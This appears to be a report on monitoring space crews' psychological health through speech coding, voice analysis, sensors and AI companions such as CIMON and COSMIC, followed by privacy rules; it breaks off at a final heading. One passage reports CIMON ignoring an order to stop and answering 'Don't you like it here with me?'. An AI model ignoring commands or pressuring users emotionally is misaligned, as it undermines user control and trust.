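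## Speech analysis of space station crews

Stuster received the astronauts' journals once a month, but their conversations with mission control reach the ground immediately and take no extra time from the crew. Psychologists at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow, which hosted Mars-500, have studied such conversations since the 1970s for signs of how cosmonauts are coping.

A monitoring system could use three kinds of information from a conversation. The words show what people report, request or complain about. The pitch, loudness, pace and pauses of the voice may reveal strain that the words leave out. Contact records show who talks to whom, how often and for how long, even when the content is unknown. The HI-SEAS badges measured loudness and contact but not words, whereas the Russian researchers have worked mostly with words.

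### The Content experiment

Between 2015 and 2018, the institute ran the "Content" experiment on the Russian side of the International Space Station. *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* (Supolkina, Shved and colleagues, 2023) analysed Russian cosmonauts' daily talk with mission control on 15 missions of 116 to 340 days. All the cosmonauts were men aged 40 to 57. The 2023 paper counts 15 cosmonauts, but *Communicative Behavior of Russian Cosmonauts* (Shved, Supolkina and colleagues, 2024) mostly counts 14, so one man may have flown two of the missions.

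The researchers identified about 164,658 relevant statements in official transcripts of the open channels. They did not use confidential conversations, such as those with psychologists. The cosmonauts knew that mission control recorded the open channels and that the recordings travelled over several networks, including the internet. Shved and colleagues assume that the men spoke quite freely anyway.

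#### How the researchers coded a statement

A statement is one complete thought, which can take a few words or several sentences. Coders assigned statements to about 25 categories. Many of these are coping strategies, the ways in which people deal with stress by tackling a problem or managing their feelings about it. The researchers then grouped the categories by whether they help to solve problems:

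- Adaptive categories include planning, initiative, accepting responsibility, trust and friendly humour.
- Neutral categories include informing, requests, lack of time, effort and searching for lost items.
- Maladaptive categories include complaints, confrontation, mistrust, avoiding responsibility, negative emotions and sarcasm.

In an invented exchange, mission control asks a cosmonaut to photograph a storage area before he replaces a filter, and he answers with five statements.

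| Invented statement | Category | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "The pump is running and the pressure is normal." | Informing | Neutral |
| "I've been looking for the spare filter for two hours." | Searching for items | Neutral |
| "Your list puts it in a locker that has been empty for weeks." | Complaint | Maladaptive |
| "Let me skip the photographs and fit it tonight." | Initiative | Adaptive |
| "Next you'll ask me to count the screws." | Sarcasm | Maladaptive |

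Two of the five statements count as maladaptive. But if the list really is wrong, mission control needs to hear the complaint. The last remark might also be a friendly joke, which would make it adaptive, and a transcript does not record tone of voice.

#### What counted as stress

The researchers expected a stressed cosmonaut to make more emotional statements and to talk more about relationships and responsibilities, such as who should decide or who was to blame. They tested this by comparing normal days with busy ones. Busy days included those on or around a spacewalk or docking, those with serious breakdowns, and days off with long hours of work.

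| Type of statement | Average, normal days | Average, busy days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coded statements | 6.34 | 14.84 | 2.3 times |
| Informing | 1.95 | 3.94 | 2.0 times |
| Planning | 0.55 | 1.20 | 2.2 times |
| Initiative | 0.80 | 1.91 | 2.4 times |
| Complaint | 0.35 | 1.24 | 3.5 times |
| Confrontation | 0.13 | 0.59 | 4.5 times |
| Negative emotions | 0.12 | 0.60 | 5.0 times |

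The cosmonauts talked more about nearly everything on busy days, so most of the individual increases aren't very informative. The increases in complaints, confrontation and negative emotions are more informative because they were faster than the increase in the total amount of talk. Negative emotions roughly doubled relative to that total.

The unit of these averages is unclear. Across 15 missions averaging 179 days, 164,658 statements come to about 61 per man per day, far more than the table shows. The averages may be per conversation, but the comparison between normal and busy days is valid in either case.

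The results show that the coding responds to workload, but not that it detects distress, because even a calm crew member can complain about a missing tool. The STRESSnet analysis of NASA's simulation crews had the same limitation.

### Did an independent measure confirm the results?

Before the experiment, four experts coded a month of station conversations using 19 categories. *Style Features in Communication of the Crews With Mission Control* (Yusupova, Shved and colleagues, 2021) reports that each expert's results correlated with the group's at 0.76 to 0.89. The experts largely agreed on which categories were common and which were rare, but they could still have disagreed about many individual statements. Their agreement also cannot show how a cosmonaut felt.

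Shved and colleagues also compared their results with weekly reports by mission control's psychologists, but they give no figure for how well the two agreed. Those psychologists also base their judgements on crew conversations, so the comparison was not fully independent, and both groups could misjudge a crew member who sounded cheerful but was not.

Comparing speech with mood questionnaire scores would be a better test of speech analysis. In *Problems and possibilities of astronauts—Ground communication content analysis validity check*, Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova (2008) proposed that changes in a person's mood scores would appear in how they communicate. They conclude in the abstract that the check produced a new objective monitoring method, but they give no figures there to support this.

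In the SIRIUS-19 simulation, Supolkina and colleagues gave the crew of six an anxiety questionnaire and coded their messages to the ground. The results pose a problem for the Content method, because an alarm triggered by complaints would have picked out the less anxious participants. The more anxious participants made no complaints or demands. They supplied about twice as much information as the others and made three times as many statements showing self-control.

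This finding is also weak. With six independent people, the statistical test could not produce an exact p-value below 0.1, yet the published values go down to 0.007. The researchers must have counted repeated measurements from the same people as separate cases. Nobody in the crew scored high for anxiety, so the study compared only low and medium levels.

### Personality, rank and the stage of the flight

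Some cosmonauts complain more than others even when nothing is wrong. Yusupova and colleagues classified the men by communication style, using categories devised by the family therapist Virginia Satir. "Computing" speakers exchange facts with little emotion, "blaming" speakers criticise and make counterproposals, and "placating" speakers seek approval and help.

Three cosmonauts with a placating communication style made about 56,200 statements, while four with a computing style made about 29,500, a difference of two and a half times per person. Placating was most common among newcomers, so it may reflect inexperience more than personality. Such large differences in how much cosmonauts talk are another reason to compare each one with his own baseline.

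The styles are not very well established. In the 2021 paper, four of the 15 men fitted none of them. In 2024, the researchers assigned all 14 men to a style: six to blaming, five to computing and three to placating.

A new job can also change how someone talks. The preprint of the 2024 paper describes a cosmonaut who accepted responsibility about twice a week before he took command of the Russian segment, eight times a week while in command, and between two and three times a week afterwards. Another commander's humorous statements fell from 8.5 to 2.8 a week after he received bad news from Earth. A psychologist would want to know about that drop, but a program that used the commander's first weeks as a baseline would have missed it because he had made almost no jokes before taking command.

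The Content papers differ on the third-quarter phenomenon. Supolkina and colleagues reported signs of it in 2023, but a year later Shved and colleagues concluded that it was mostly absent from six-month flights and might appear in missions of a year or more. Their evidence from prolonged flight is a curve fitted to just four points, one per quarter. The curve for all coping statements is slightly higher in the fourth quarter than in the third, which looks more like a steady build-up than a third-quarter peak.

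### The 2025 proposal

Yusupova and Supolkina (2025), in *Present-Day Russian Space Psychology*, propose a fuller method that analyses both the content and the sound of speech. They argue that mission control's routine analysis has hardly changed since the 1980s and depends too much on individual experts, whose judgements become more subjective as they form an opinion of a cosmonaut. Content coding is more systematic but takes a lot of work and needs several experts at once.

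Their plan has several stages:

1. A program takes over the sorting of statements into categories. The researchers were already introducing this at mission control when they wrote.
2. Speech recognition replaces the present transcripts, which they describe as far from ideal.
3. Acoustic analysis provides a second set of data to compare with the words.
4. On distant missions, the system runs on board and could supply information to AI assistants that support the crew.

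If the transcripts lose or distort part of what cosmonauts say, the 164,658 statements in the original experiment contain those errors too.

Yusupova and Supolkina give no test results for the combined method. Automation would make the coding faster and more consistent, but a consistent program can still misclassify a justified complaint as distress. They argue that tests and questionnaires do not work with highly intelligent people in extreme conditions. If that is true, it is unclear what they could check the new method against. They suggest building on private psychological conferences, which would provide more candid material, but these are strictly confidential.

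### The sound of the voice

In the Pilot-M experiment, researchers measured the pitch of cosmonauts' voices on Mir and the International Space Station. Lebedeva, Shved and Gushchin (2020), in *The Potentials of Computer Analyzing the Acoustic Characteristics of a Human Speech*, explain that earlier acoustic studies usually had speakers repeat standard phrases at set times, with special arrangements to keep out noise. Such recordings are easy to compare but are a poor test of a system meant to analyse ordinary conversation. The lack of effective noise reduction had been the main obstacle to using voice analysis in extreme conditions.

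#### Three days in a water bath

*Assessment of the Psychophysiological State of Female Operators Under Simulated Microgravity* (Lebedeva, Shved and Savinkina, 2022) compared voices directly with questionnaires. Six women aged 24 to 39 spent three days in dry immersion, which simulates weightlessness by floating a person in water, separated from it by waterproof fabric. The women recorded a spoken report every morning and evening, with a microphone 15 centimetres from the mouth, and completed mood and anxiety questionnaires twice a day.

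Higher pitch and more pauses were associated with more anxiety, hostility and depressed mood. In five of the six women, average pitch and self-reported depression scores both fell between the first evening and the following morning.

Loudness was less consistently related to anxiety. All six women spoke more loudly on the first evening, when anxiety peaked, but across the whole experiment quieter speech tended to go with more anxiety. The researchers tested many combinations of voice and mood measures in a few recordings from six people, so some of the correlations may be due to chance. The questionnaires and recordings were also at least about two hours apart, so the women's moods could have changed in between.

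#### Four months in SIRIUS-19

Supolkina and colleagues also analysed the voices of the SIRIUS-19 crew. Pitch and loudness were above average for the first four days, then returned to each person's norm. They rose again between days 8 and 12. The researchers link this second rise to the start of the five-minute communication delay, but the delay began on day 11, so it cannot explain the first three days of the rise.

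From the second month, everyone's pitch was higher in the evening than in the morning, which the researchers say was probably due to fatigue. Yet pitch fell over the mission as a whole, even though they also suggest that the crew may have been growing mentally exhausted. If fatigue raises pitch, the two explanations are hard to reconcile. The conflict remains unresolved because the study reports no comparison between the voice measurements and the anxiety questionnaire.

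The recordings were least complete during the simulated Moon landing, when the crew split up and technical problems became common. A monitoring system on a real mission could lose data at similarly important moments.

### When a crew talks less

The SIRIUS-19 crew made 320 phone calls to mission control in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in total. In the last ten days, when live calls were possible again, they made only 34, lasting 77 minutes. There are at least three explanations for a decline like this:

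- **Autonomy:** The crew has learned the work and needs less advice.
- **Fatigue:** People lack the energy for conversations they can avoid.
- **Resentment:** The crew is tired of mission control. In interviews after station flights, cosmonauts indicated that they sometimes avoided sessions because they found the ground's help overprotective and controlling.

Other records could help show whether a crew is asking fewer questions because of independence, lack of sleep or resentment. A crew that still completes its work has probably become more independent, and wristbands may show whether its members are short of sleep. Resentment is harder to identify because a resentful crew can be both competent and well rested.

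Changes in how much a crew talks are hard to interpret. Station crews talked more on busy days. On flights of three to six months, they also tended to talk more in the first three to four weeks and the last four to six, though this pattern was not statistically significant. A quiet period in the middle of a flight may therefore be normal.

The Content researchers believe that cosmonauts sometimes take out their irritation with crewmates on mission control, because it is safer to quarrel with someone on the ground. The controller may also have provoked the argument. Judith Buchheim, who reviewed the 2024 paper, suspected that ground staff had unintentionally influenced some of the conversations. A system that codes only the crew's speech would attribute the effects of a controller's rudeness to the cosmonaut's mood.

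### What current AI can detect on Earth

Far larger samples are available outside spaceflight. In *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026) trained a model on recordings of more than 23,000 people in the United States. The three researchers then worked for Kintsugi, a company developing voice tests for these conditions. Participants spoke English into their own phones, tablets or laptops about neutral subjects such as a favourite holiday. They also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and a similar one for anxiety.

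The researchers adapted a speech-recognition model to predict the questionnaire scores. It reached 71% sensitivity and specificity on about 5,000 people whose voices were not in the training data. This is among the most useful evidence available because the test used a large sample of new speakers, who recorded themselves outside a laboratory. But participants were asked to avoid background noise, so the result does not show how accurate the model would be with the fans and radio links of a spacecraft.

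Words and sound were about equally informative. For depression, an early sound-only model reached 67.5%, a model using only transcribed words 68.3%, and a combination 70.0%. A better training method later raised the sound-only result to 69.7%. The combination's small advantage offers limited support for the Russian plan to use both.

If 2% of days are bad, as in the earlier false-alarm example, only about 5% of this model's alarms would be correct. Even that figure is optimistic, because the model was trained to distinguish between people, not between one person's good and bad days. Each participant made all their recordings within a few minutes, so the data contain no examples of someone becoming depressed.

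*The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker* (de Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that recorded adults' voices before and after a stressful event. Such experiments can show how the voice reacts to a known event, but a crew psychologist would often be looking for a gradual change with no obvious beginning.

#### New speakers and new languages

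Voice programs, like the stress classifier for pilots, do better on people whose data they were trained on. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in recordings of 52 Mandarin speakers. The F1 score was 0.856 when segments from the same people appeared in both the training and test data, but 0.628 when the test speakers were new. The first score was higher because the program had partly learned to recognise the speakers, whose diagnoses were in its training data.

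Depression was much harder to detect when the language changed. The main method, trained on English and tested on Mandarin, found only one of the five depressed speakers, and two simpler methods found none. A larger speech model did better within English but worse on Mandarin. The test was very small. The two sets of recordings also differed in the speakers' ages and the type of interview, so language may not explain the whole drop.

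Some vocal signs of depression transfer between languages better than others. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites research in which slower speech was consistently linked to more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch. Pitch is likely to be less useful in languages such as Mandarin, where it changes the meaning of words. Performance can vary between languages even when a program is trained separately for each. One design had an F1 score of 0.81 on a Chinese dataset but 0.67 on an English one.

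There is less evidence on accents. Abramenko and colleagues recruited people from all 50 US states, but everyone spoke English, and Pattanayak's group compared languages rather than accents. A Russian cosmonaut speaking English may pause to find a word, and a program trained on native speakers could misclassify the pause as a sign of low mood.

### What would carry over to a crew

Speech analysis is in some ways easier with a space crew than with the general public. Station crews hold planning conferences with mission control every morning and evening, so a program could compare the same people, in the same routine, over many months. It would only need to detect a change in a familiar voice, rather than recognise depression in a stranger. Each person's baseline should cover every language they use on board, since switching from Russian to English could otherwise look like a change in mood.

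The existing models' training labels would be less suitable for space station crews. *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) points out that most earlier research used volunteers whose depression was assessed by questionnaire, not patients with a clinical diagnosis. A model trained on those answers also learns any underreporting in them. Astronauts also have much lower rates of depression than the people in Abramenko's sample, whose average score was slightly below the usual threshold for moderate depression.

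Professional habits also differ. Cosmonauts learn to give short, factual reports, while the American participants chatted about holidays and music for a minute or more. NASA astronauts' habit of praising ground teams could also mislead a program that analyzes text. Their voices might reveal more, because people find pitch and pauses harder to control than words. But the women in the immersion experiment tried to sound calm and confident even though they had little to lose by sounding anxious. A cosmonaut who hopes to fly again has a stronger reason to do so. None of these studies tested whether a program can detect distress in a trained speaker who is trying to hide it.

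## AI assistants that talk with the crew

An assistant that talks with a cosmonaut can ask him about things he leaves unsaid, which a program that only listens to radio traffic has to infer. On the way to Mars, the assistant could also answer immediately, while a reply from a psychologist on Earth might take 44 minutes.

An AI assistant that talks with the crew collects evidence about them even if its designers intend it only to offer support. Suppose an astronaut tells it one night that she cannot stand the commander. The software has to store that remark to be of much use to her the following week, and the record is evidence of her mood and of a conflict in the crew. It is probably better evidence than any sensor reading, because it comes from her. But she made the remark to get help, and if the system also sends warnings to a flight surgeon, confiding in it could keep her off a later mission.

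Human therapists face a similar conflict. In *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment*, Logan Smith (2024) notes that the American Psychological Association's ethics code warns psychologists about treating people they already have another relationship with. Smith therefore advises against having one crew member treat another and recommends research on automated psychotherapy, in which a computer leads the client through lessons and exercises. Clients who type cannot be overheard, but these programs also assess symptoms with standard questionnaires, so they avoid the conflict only if no one else sees the client's scores.

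### CIMON

CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion) is a plastic sphere weighing about five kilograms that uses internal fans to move around the space station's European laboratory. Airbus built it for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and IBM supplied the language software. The German astronaut Alexander Gerst first worked with it in a 90-minute session on 15 November 2018. CIMON can display instructions, record video and answer spoken questions. In DLR's *International Space Station* (2018), the project adviser Judith Buchheim says it could reduce astronauts' stress by helping with their workload.

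The first version sometimes caused irritation. Smith, Peters and colleagues (2023) describe in *Off-World Mental Health* how it failed to switch off on command, so the astronaut had to repeat himself. When he asked it to stop playing music, it replied, "Don't you like it here with me?" Observers found this funny, but a crew that depended on the assistant might find it manipulative. Such behavior would also complicate monitoring, because the software could record annoyance it had caused.

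The second version, CIMON-2, could analyse emotion. One IBM program turned speech into text and another checked the language for emotion (Foley, *AI-Powered Astronaut Assistant Returns to Space with "Emotional Intelligence"*, 2019). Companies used the same technology to judge the tone of customers contacting their service centres. The analysis ran in IBM's cloud, which DLR's *CIMON-2 is on its way to the ISS* (2019) places in Frankfurt. This design needs a fast link to Earth, so it would be of little use near Mars.

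ESA's *Luca meets space cyber assistant Cimon* (2020) reports that the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano tested Cimon's mood detection in February 2020, on the last weekend of his mission. DLR's *CIMON-2 makes its debut on the ISS* (2020) describes successful tests of flying to a named place and taking pictures on command. On emotion, it says only that an astronaut can switch on the analysis and that the assistant can then respond with empathy. Neither agency gives an accuracy figure or compares the results with Parmitano's own account of his mood. The test showed that the software could run during a conversation on the station, but almost nothing about how well it read emotion.

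Later work with CIMON has had other aims. IBM's *German Japanese Space Agencies Achieve Robotics Milestone Aboard International Space Station* describes a demonstration in which the Japanese astronaut Takuya Onishi gave CIMON voice commands to steer a second robot in another module and find hidden objects.

### COSMIC

COSMIC is much closer to a confidant. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026), in *COSMIC*, describe the system, which a team led from the University of Kent is testing in analog missions at the LunAres station in Poland. It has four main parts:

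- A large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, writes the replies.
- A memory stores the current conversation and earlier ones, so COSMIC can refer to past events and to things the user has disclosed.
- An image generator produces a talking face whose expression and posture match the emotional tone of the conversation.
- A gateway opens other tools, such as guided meditation and instructions for simulated spacewalks.

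The researchers hope the memory will build trust by giving user and assistant a "shared history", but this history also contains personal disclosures. The team deletes audio after transcription and replaces names with codes, but in a small crew, a complaint about a particular repair or quarrel could still identify the speaker. The researchers designed COSMIC to let users lead the conversations and not to probe. This protects privacy, but it also means that a crew member who has withdrawn from everyone else can avoid talking to COSMIC.

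#### The planned trial and the pilot

The planned trial will have up to 30 participants, who will talk with COSMIC for at least 20 minutes a day on 14-day missions. Questionnaires will cover loneliness, stress, mood, cohesion and opinions of the system, and the researchers will also record heart rhythm and sleep. They will compare the results with existing data from the University of Central Florida instead of having some LunAres crews go without COSMIC. Any difference between the two sets of crews or missions could therefore look like an effect of the assistant.

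Only pilot results are available so far. Average loneliness fell from 40.4 before the mission to 36.6 after it, on a scale that normally runs from 20 to 80, and average stress fell from 18.4 to 17.0. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues do not state how many people took part, but the figures suggest there were five. The averages for all 16 single-item ratings of COSMIC are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if five people gave whole-number answers, and the standard deviations are also consistent with five participants.

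The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show that COSMIC caused either change. People who spend two weeks together may feel less lonely because they have made friends, and finishing a mission can relieve stress. The stress questionnaire normally asks about the past month, so answers given after a 14-day mission would partly describe life before it.

Participants were lukewarm about COSMIC. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave it 1.45 for being easy to understand, but only 0.10 for attractiveness and −0.20 for being stimulating. In another questionnaire, they rated it 4.40 for friendliness but only 2.20 for both warmth and trustworthiness, and they rated it higher for "weird" (3.20) than for "likeable" (2.60). Results from a separate trust questionnaire were somewhat better. The researchers conclude that COSMIC is starting to work as a credible companion, but this conclusion is more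 favorable than the scores justify.

The researchers could have used the pilot to test whether COSMIC can detect mood problems, but they report no such test. Two participants had "severely" elevated scores in their daily mood records early in the mission, which the researchers say may reflect adjustment to isolation. Comparing those records with what the two participants told COSMIC on the same days would show whether the conversations contained warning signs.

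### Does talking to a chatbot help?

Larger studies on Earth have had mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes with a chatbot, another person or YouTube, or doing nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness in the short term. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer experiment there. For two weeks, 296 new students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

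The two results are compatible, since a pleasant 15 minutes may not change how lonely someone feels after two weeks. The longer experiment is more relevant to a crew. It also suggests a simple alternative for a Mars mission, because people can exchange texts despite the signal delay. However, the experiment did not include a delay.

An AI companion could also draw people away from their crewmates. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people that measured loneliness, contact with other people, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. COSMIC's published plan includes team cohesion but lists no measure of dependence.

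### Three studies in an MIT thesis

Golda Nguyen's 2025 MIT thesis, *Towards Intelligent Psycho-Social Support to Augment Behavioral Health Management in Isolated Environments*, divides the problem into three tasks: working out who is at risk, assessing how they are, and helping them. Nguyen studied each task in a different group of people.

For the first, she built statistical models of mood and anxiety among civilians isolated during the COVID-19 pandemic, using personality traits, behaviour and social surroundings. She intended the models to inform risk estimates for future private astronauts, who are more like the general public than career astronauts are. But people in lockdown could usually phone a friend without delay, and many lived with their families or alone, not with colleagues.

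The second study tested whether a program could label the emotions in analog astronauts' personal journals, which were much like those Jack Stuster collected from space station crews. Nguyen compared simple word lists, older machine learning methods and transformers, the neural networks on which current language models are based. Transformers were better at recognising negative emotions, but overall the word lists performed about as well as the machine learning methods. For a warning system, the advantage on negative emotions may matter more than the overall score. Word lists let an astronaut check which words triggered a label.

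The third study tested ways to get people to open up. Participants from the general public wrote about their thoughts alone, discussed them with a chatbot, or wrote first and then talked to the chatbot. They shared more and spent longer when they did both, though part of this increase may come from having two activities instead of one. Sharing more does not prove that anyone felt better, but it would give a monitoring program more to analyse.

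Lonelier participants felt less comfortable and engaged less, although they showed similar gains in how much they wrote and how long they spent. An assistant could therefore have the most trouble reaching the people it is meant to help. Nguyen's abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of these effects. None of the three studies tested a system that both detects a problem in a crew member and treats it.

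### Nineteen studies, none of them on AI

In *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space*, Sharp, Kelson and colleagues (2025) searched for studies that used virtual reality or AI to improve mood in isolated and confined environments, or that tested a tool intended for such environments. They found 19 eligible studies among 3,390 records, all about virtual reality and none about AI.

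The search ended in April 2024, before COSMIC and Nguyen's thesis, and covered only published work in English. Among the few AI projects that came close was ANSIBLE, a virtual-reality system that HI-SEAS crews used to keep in touch with family and friends. It was supposed to include a virtual assistant that would monitor well-being through conversation, but Sharp and colleagues could not tell from the later papers whether or how the crews used the assistant.

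Even the virtual-reality evidence is limited. Eleven of the 19 studies were small pilots that compared the same people under different conditions. None qualified as a randomised controlled trial, and none included an astronaut. The reviewers rated the quality as generally high, but judged most of the studies by the standards for non-randomised research.

Interest in virtual reality faded over time at a Canadian military station that housed up to 120 people, while crews in the cramped HI-SEAS dome found it more beneficial. Trials of AI companions could be misleading for similar reasons. Any benefit seen in a 14-day chatbot trial could come from novelty and fade, and results from a large station could understate the chatbot's value to a crew of six.

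### What prospective users say

Much of the discussion about what astronauts want comes from researchers. In a viewpoint article that did not survey users, Smith, Peters and colleagues argue that whether astronauts accept a digital counsellor may depend on whether they trust its promises of confidentiality. They also recommend that an assistant explain its suggestions and leave the choice to the user, since people who feel controlled may become irritated or defiant.

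Their advice is risky if a long mission impairs an astronaut's judgement, because a system that always respects the user's choices would then obey someone who is too ill to choose well. Bioethics Today's *Concerns of Mental Health Amongst the Stars* is more optimistic, arguing that astronauts can give informed consent and are better than average users at recognising the limits of AI. That is plausible before launch, but an astronaut with delirium or severe depression may have lost the judgement that the argument relies on.

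Anderson (2026) surveyed prospective users for *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*. The survey went to a specialised group of 123 people, and 25 (about 20%) replied. Most of the 25 had experience as astronauts or in analog missions.

None of the 25 respondents wanted AI to make decisions fully autonomously. They preferred an "assistant" under human supervision, considered it essential that people could always override it, and had only moderate trust in it. All of them wanted to help develop and train the systems they would use. This unanimity may partly reflect who replied, because people interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, and the 98 who did not reply may think differently.

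The survey covered AI use across a spacecraft, including navigation and life support, so it is only indirect evidence about emotional support. Still, an assistant that reported a crew member's distress on its own authority would conflict with almost everything the respondents asked for.

### From a bad week to an alert

An engineer five months into a flight to Mars might sleep an hour less than usual each night for a week and start sending curt messages to mission control. An AI assistant could first ask her a question in private, then offer help, and finally alert someone else.

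#### Two weak signals

The sleep signal is fairly reliable, since the Mars-500 wristband distinguished sleep from wakefulness well. The messages are much weaker evidence, because crews write less when they become more independent, and tests of speech and text have so far been too inaccurate to diagnose anyone.

A short calculation shows how much the two signals add up to. Each one multiplies the odds of serious distress:

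New odds = old odds × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

If serious distress again occurs on 2% of days, the odds are 2 to 98, or 0.020. If the sleep alarm has 80% sensitivity and specificity, it multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the message alarm has only 60% for each, it multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. When both alarms go off, the odds rise to about 0.12, a probability of 11%.

Even that is too high if the two signals have the same cause. A failing pump could keep the engineer awake and leave her no time to write.

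#### A private question

At 11%, about nine out of ten questions would go to someone who is not in serious distress. That is acceptable if the assistant only mentions the crew member's short sleep and asks what is causing it, and nobody else sees the exchange. Nguyen's third study suggests letting the crew member write down their thoughts before the chatbot joins in. No published trial appears to have tested unprompted questions in an isolated crew. CIMON-2 analysed emotion at the astronaut's request or as part of an experiment, and users start the conversations with COSMIC.

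One wrong guess at this stage does little harm. If the assistant keeps guessing wrong, the crew member may ignore it or start padding her messages to stop it from commenting, which would make them unreliable as a sign of her psychological health.

Her answer could be more informative than both signals together. Of 1,000 such questions, about 109 would reach someone in serious distress. The table assumes that 5% of the people asked the other 891 also say they need help, and shows how the results change if distressed people are less candid because they fear an alert.

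| Share of distressed people who admit it | Correct requests for help | Other requests for help | Share that are correct | Distressed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 55 | 45 | 55% | 55 |
| One in five | 22 | 45 | 33% | 87 |

The percentages are guesses, but they quantify the conflict between the two roles. A system that threatened to report people would lose more than half of the correct answers it could otherwise get.

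#### An offer of help

The right help depends on the cause. If the schedule is keeping a crew member awake, mission control can change it. If she is depressed or anxious, the assistant could offer a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Logan Smith cites a review in which internet versions worked on Earth for depression, several anxiety disorders and other conditions, but notes that little is known about how well automated therapy would work in space.

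When an assistant gives advice, a wrong inference about a crew member can cause medical harm. If too much carbon dioxide is making her confused and short-tempered, suggesting a breathing exercise would delay the repair needed to lower the level. Smith, Peters and colleagues give a related example, in which software encourages someone to manage a problem alone when asking others for support would be better.

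#### An alert to someone else

Automatic alerts about a crew member's mental state are the last step and the one with the least evidence. No test of such alerts has been published for any of the systems described here, and who should receive them is a separate question of rules and consent. The case for an alert is strongest when a crew member says she may harm herself, because the alert then rests on her own words and waiting could be fatal. Short sleep, curt messages and a refusal to talk would be a much weaker basis.

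Suppose an AI system raises an alert about a crew member's psychological health because she is sleeping badly and writing less. The alert is wrong, and a noisy fan is keeping her awake. The commander takes her off a spacewalk, and in a crew of six, the others soon work out why. They become careful around her and stop talking when she comes in. She sleeps worse and writes even less, so the new sensor data seem to confirm the false alert. On a submarine she might later transfer to another boat, but on a space mission she has to live with the same five people until it ends.

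The absence of an alert can also mislead the crew. If a crew member is in trouble but tells the assistant that she is fine, it may stop asking. A crewmate who has noticed that something is wrong might then say nothing, assuming that the system would have sent an alert.

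## Who may see the data

Suppose Ana is the only doctor in a crew of six on a long simulated Mars mission. Her wristband records two weeks of short sleep, and a program that analyses her voice rates her mood as low. This information could get her help or damage her career, depending on who sees it.

| Reader | What a warning could help them do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Go to bed earlier or talk to someone she trusts | She ignores it, or worries about a score that is wrong |
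| Her crewmates | Take over some of her work and keep her company | They gossip about her or avoid her |
| The commander | Give a dangerous task to someone else | A false alarm makes the commander doubt her |
| The flight surgeon | Ask about her symptoms and offer treatment | The surgeon wrongly declares her unfit to fly |
| Managers | Lighten the crew's schedule | They pass her over for the next mission |
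| Researchers | Check whether the warning was right | They publish details that identify her |
| The public | Judge whether the agency looks after its crews | Strangers speculate about her health for years |

Most monitoring systems for space crews collect data for research. In their article on well-being technology for deep space, Smith and colleagues note that the results could also go to the user or to a decision-maker such as the commander. If only the user receives them, she can act on a warning without anyone else knowing she received it.

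### The flight surgeon's two jobs

A flight surgeon treats astronauts and also judges whether they are fit to fly. These two jobs conflict when an astronaut has a problem to disclose, such as being unable to cope, because the flight surgeon may then have to ground them.

NASA's medical system handles both astronauts' care and their certification to fly. Its medical standard sets the requirements for selecting astronauts and recertifying them every year. A 2007 review of astronaut health care for NASA covered flight certification, psychological testing, the quality of treatment and privacy together.

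A diagnosis does not automatically end an astronaut's career. NASA's *Waivered Health Conditions* explains that applicants with some disqualifying conditions cannot get a waiver. An astronaut who develops one of these conditions after selection may still get one if the condition has been treated or has resolved and the medical team finds the astronaut fit for duty. This is a good reason to seek treatment early, but flights are scarce, so even a temporary restriction could keep someone off a crew.

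It has long been uncertain how much a flight surgeon may reveal. Astronauts, flight surgeons and NASA staff told the National Academies committee for *Safe Passage* (2001) that they believed the Privacy Act, a US law of 1974, prohibited sharing any astronaut's medical data, in any form, with anyone except that astronaut and the flight surgeon. The committee was not sure they were right, and pointed out that confidentiality is limited in places such as prisons and the military, where a clinician has duties to both the patient and the organisation.

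Even under the strictest reading of medical confidentiality, a flight surgeon can declare Ana unfit without revealing her diagnosis, and her managers can guess a good deal from that decision alone.

An agency could have one doctor treat Ana and another certify her. NASA already separates the private psychological conference from the flight surgeon's medical conference. But a certifying doctor who knows nothing about the treatment might clear someone who is seriously ill, so the agency would still need a rule for when the treating doctor must disclose a problem.

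### What the space station's rules protect

The International Space Station's partner agencies have agreed on a Code of Conduct for crews. The US version appears in *Part 1214—Space Flight* of the federal regulations, published online in the eCFR. During and after a mission, crew members may not use or disclose a crewmate's medical information, private family conversations or other private information without that person's consent. Medical data from routine monitoring and experiments must be sent through private, secure channels, and astronauts keep access to their own data.

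As an exception to confidentiality, a crew member may disclose private information when the immediate safety of the crew requires it, or to protect the station, its equipment or its payloads, including experiments. Read literally, this exception could allow someone to reveal a crewmate's insomnia to protect an expensive instrument.

The commander's powers are broader still, and extend to data and personal belongings on board where necessary to protect the crew's "safety and well-being" or the station. A commander could argue that reading Ana's mood scores would help protect her well-being, and she could reply that nobody is in immediate danger. The Code does not state which clause takes priority. The flight director on the ground passes disputes about the commander's authority to the appropriate officials, which would be slow for a crew near Mars.

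The ban on using or disclosing private information applies to crew members. What managers on the ground may see therefore depends on other agency rules and on national law.

The Code also dates from 2000, before programs could estimate a person's mood from ordinary conversation. Medical conferences are private, but the Russian "Content" researchers used transcripts of the station's open radio channels. It is unclear whether a mood score calculated from an open channel would count as private medical information.

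### Research consent and required monitoring

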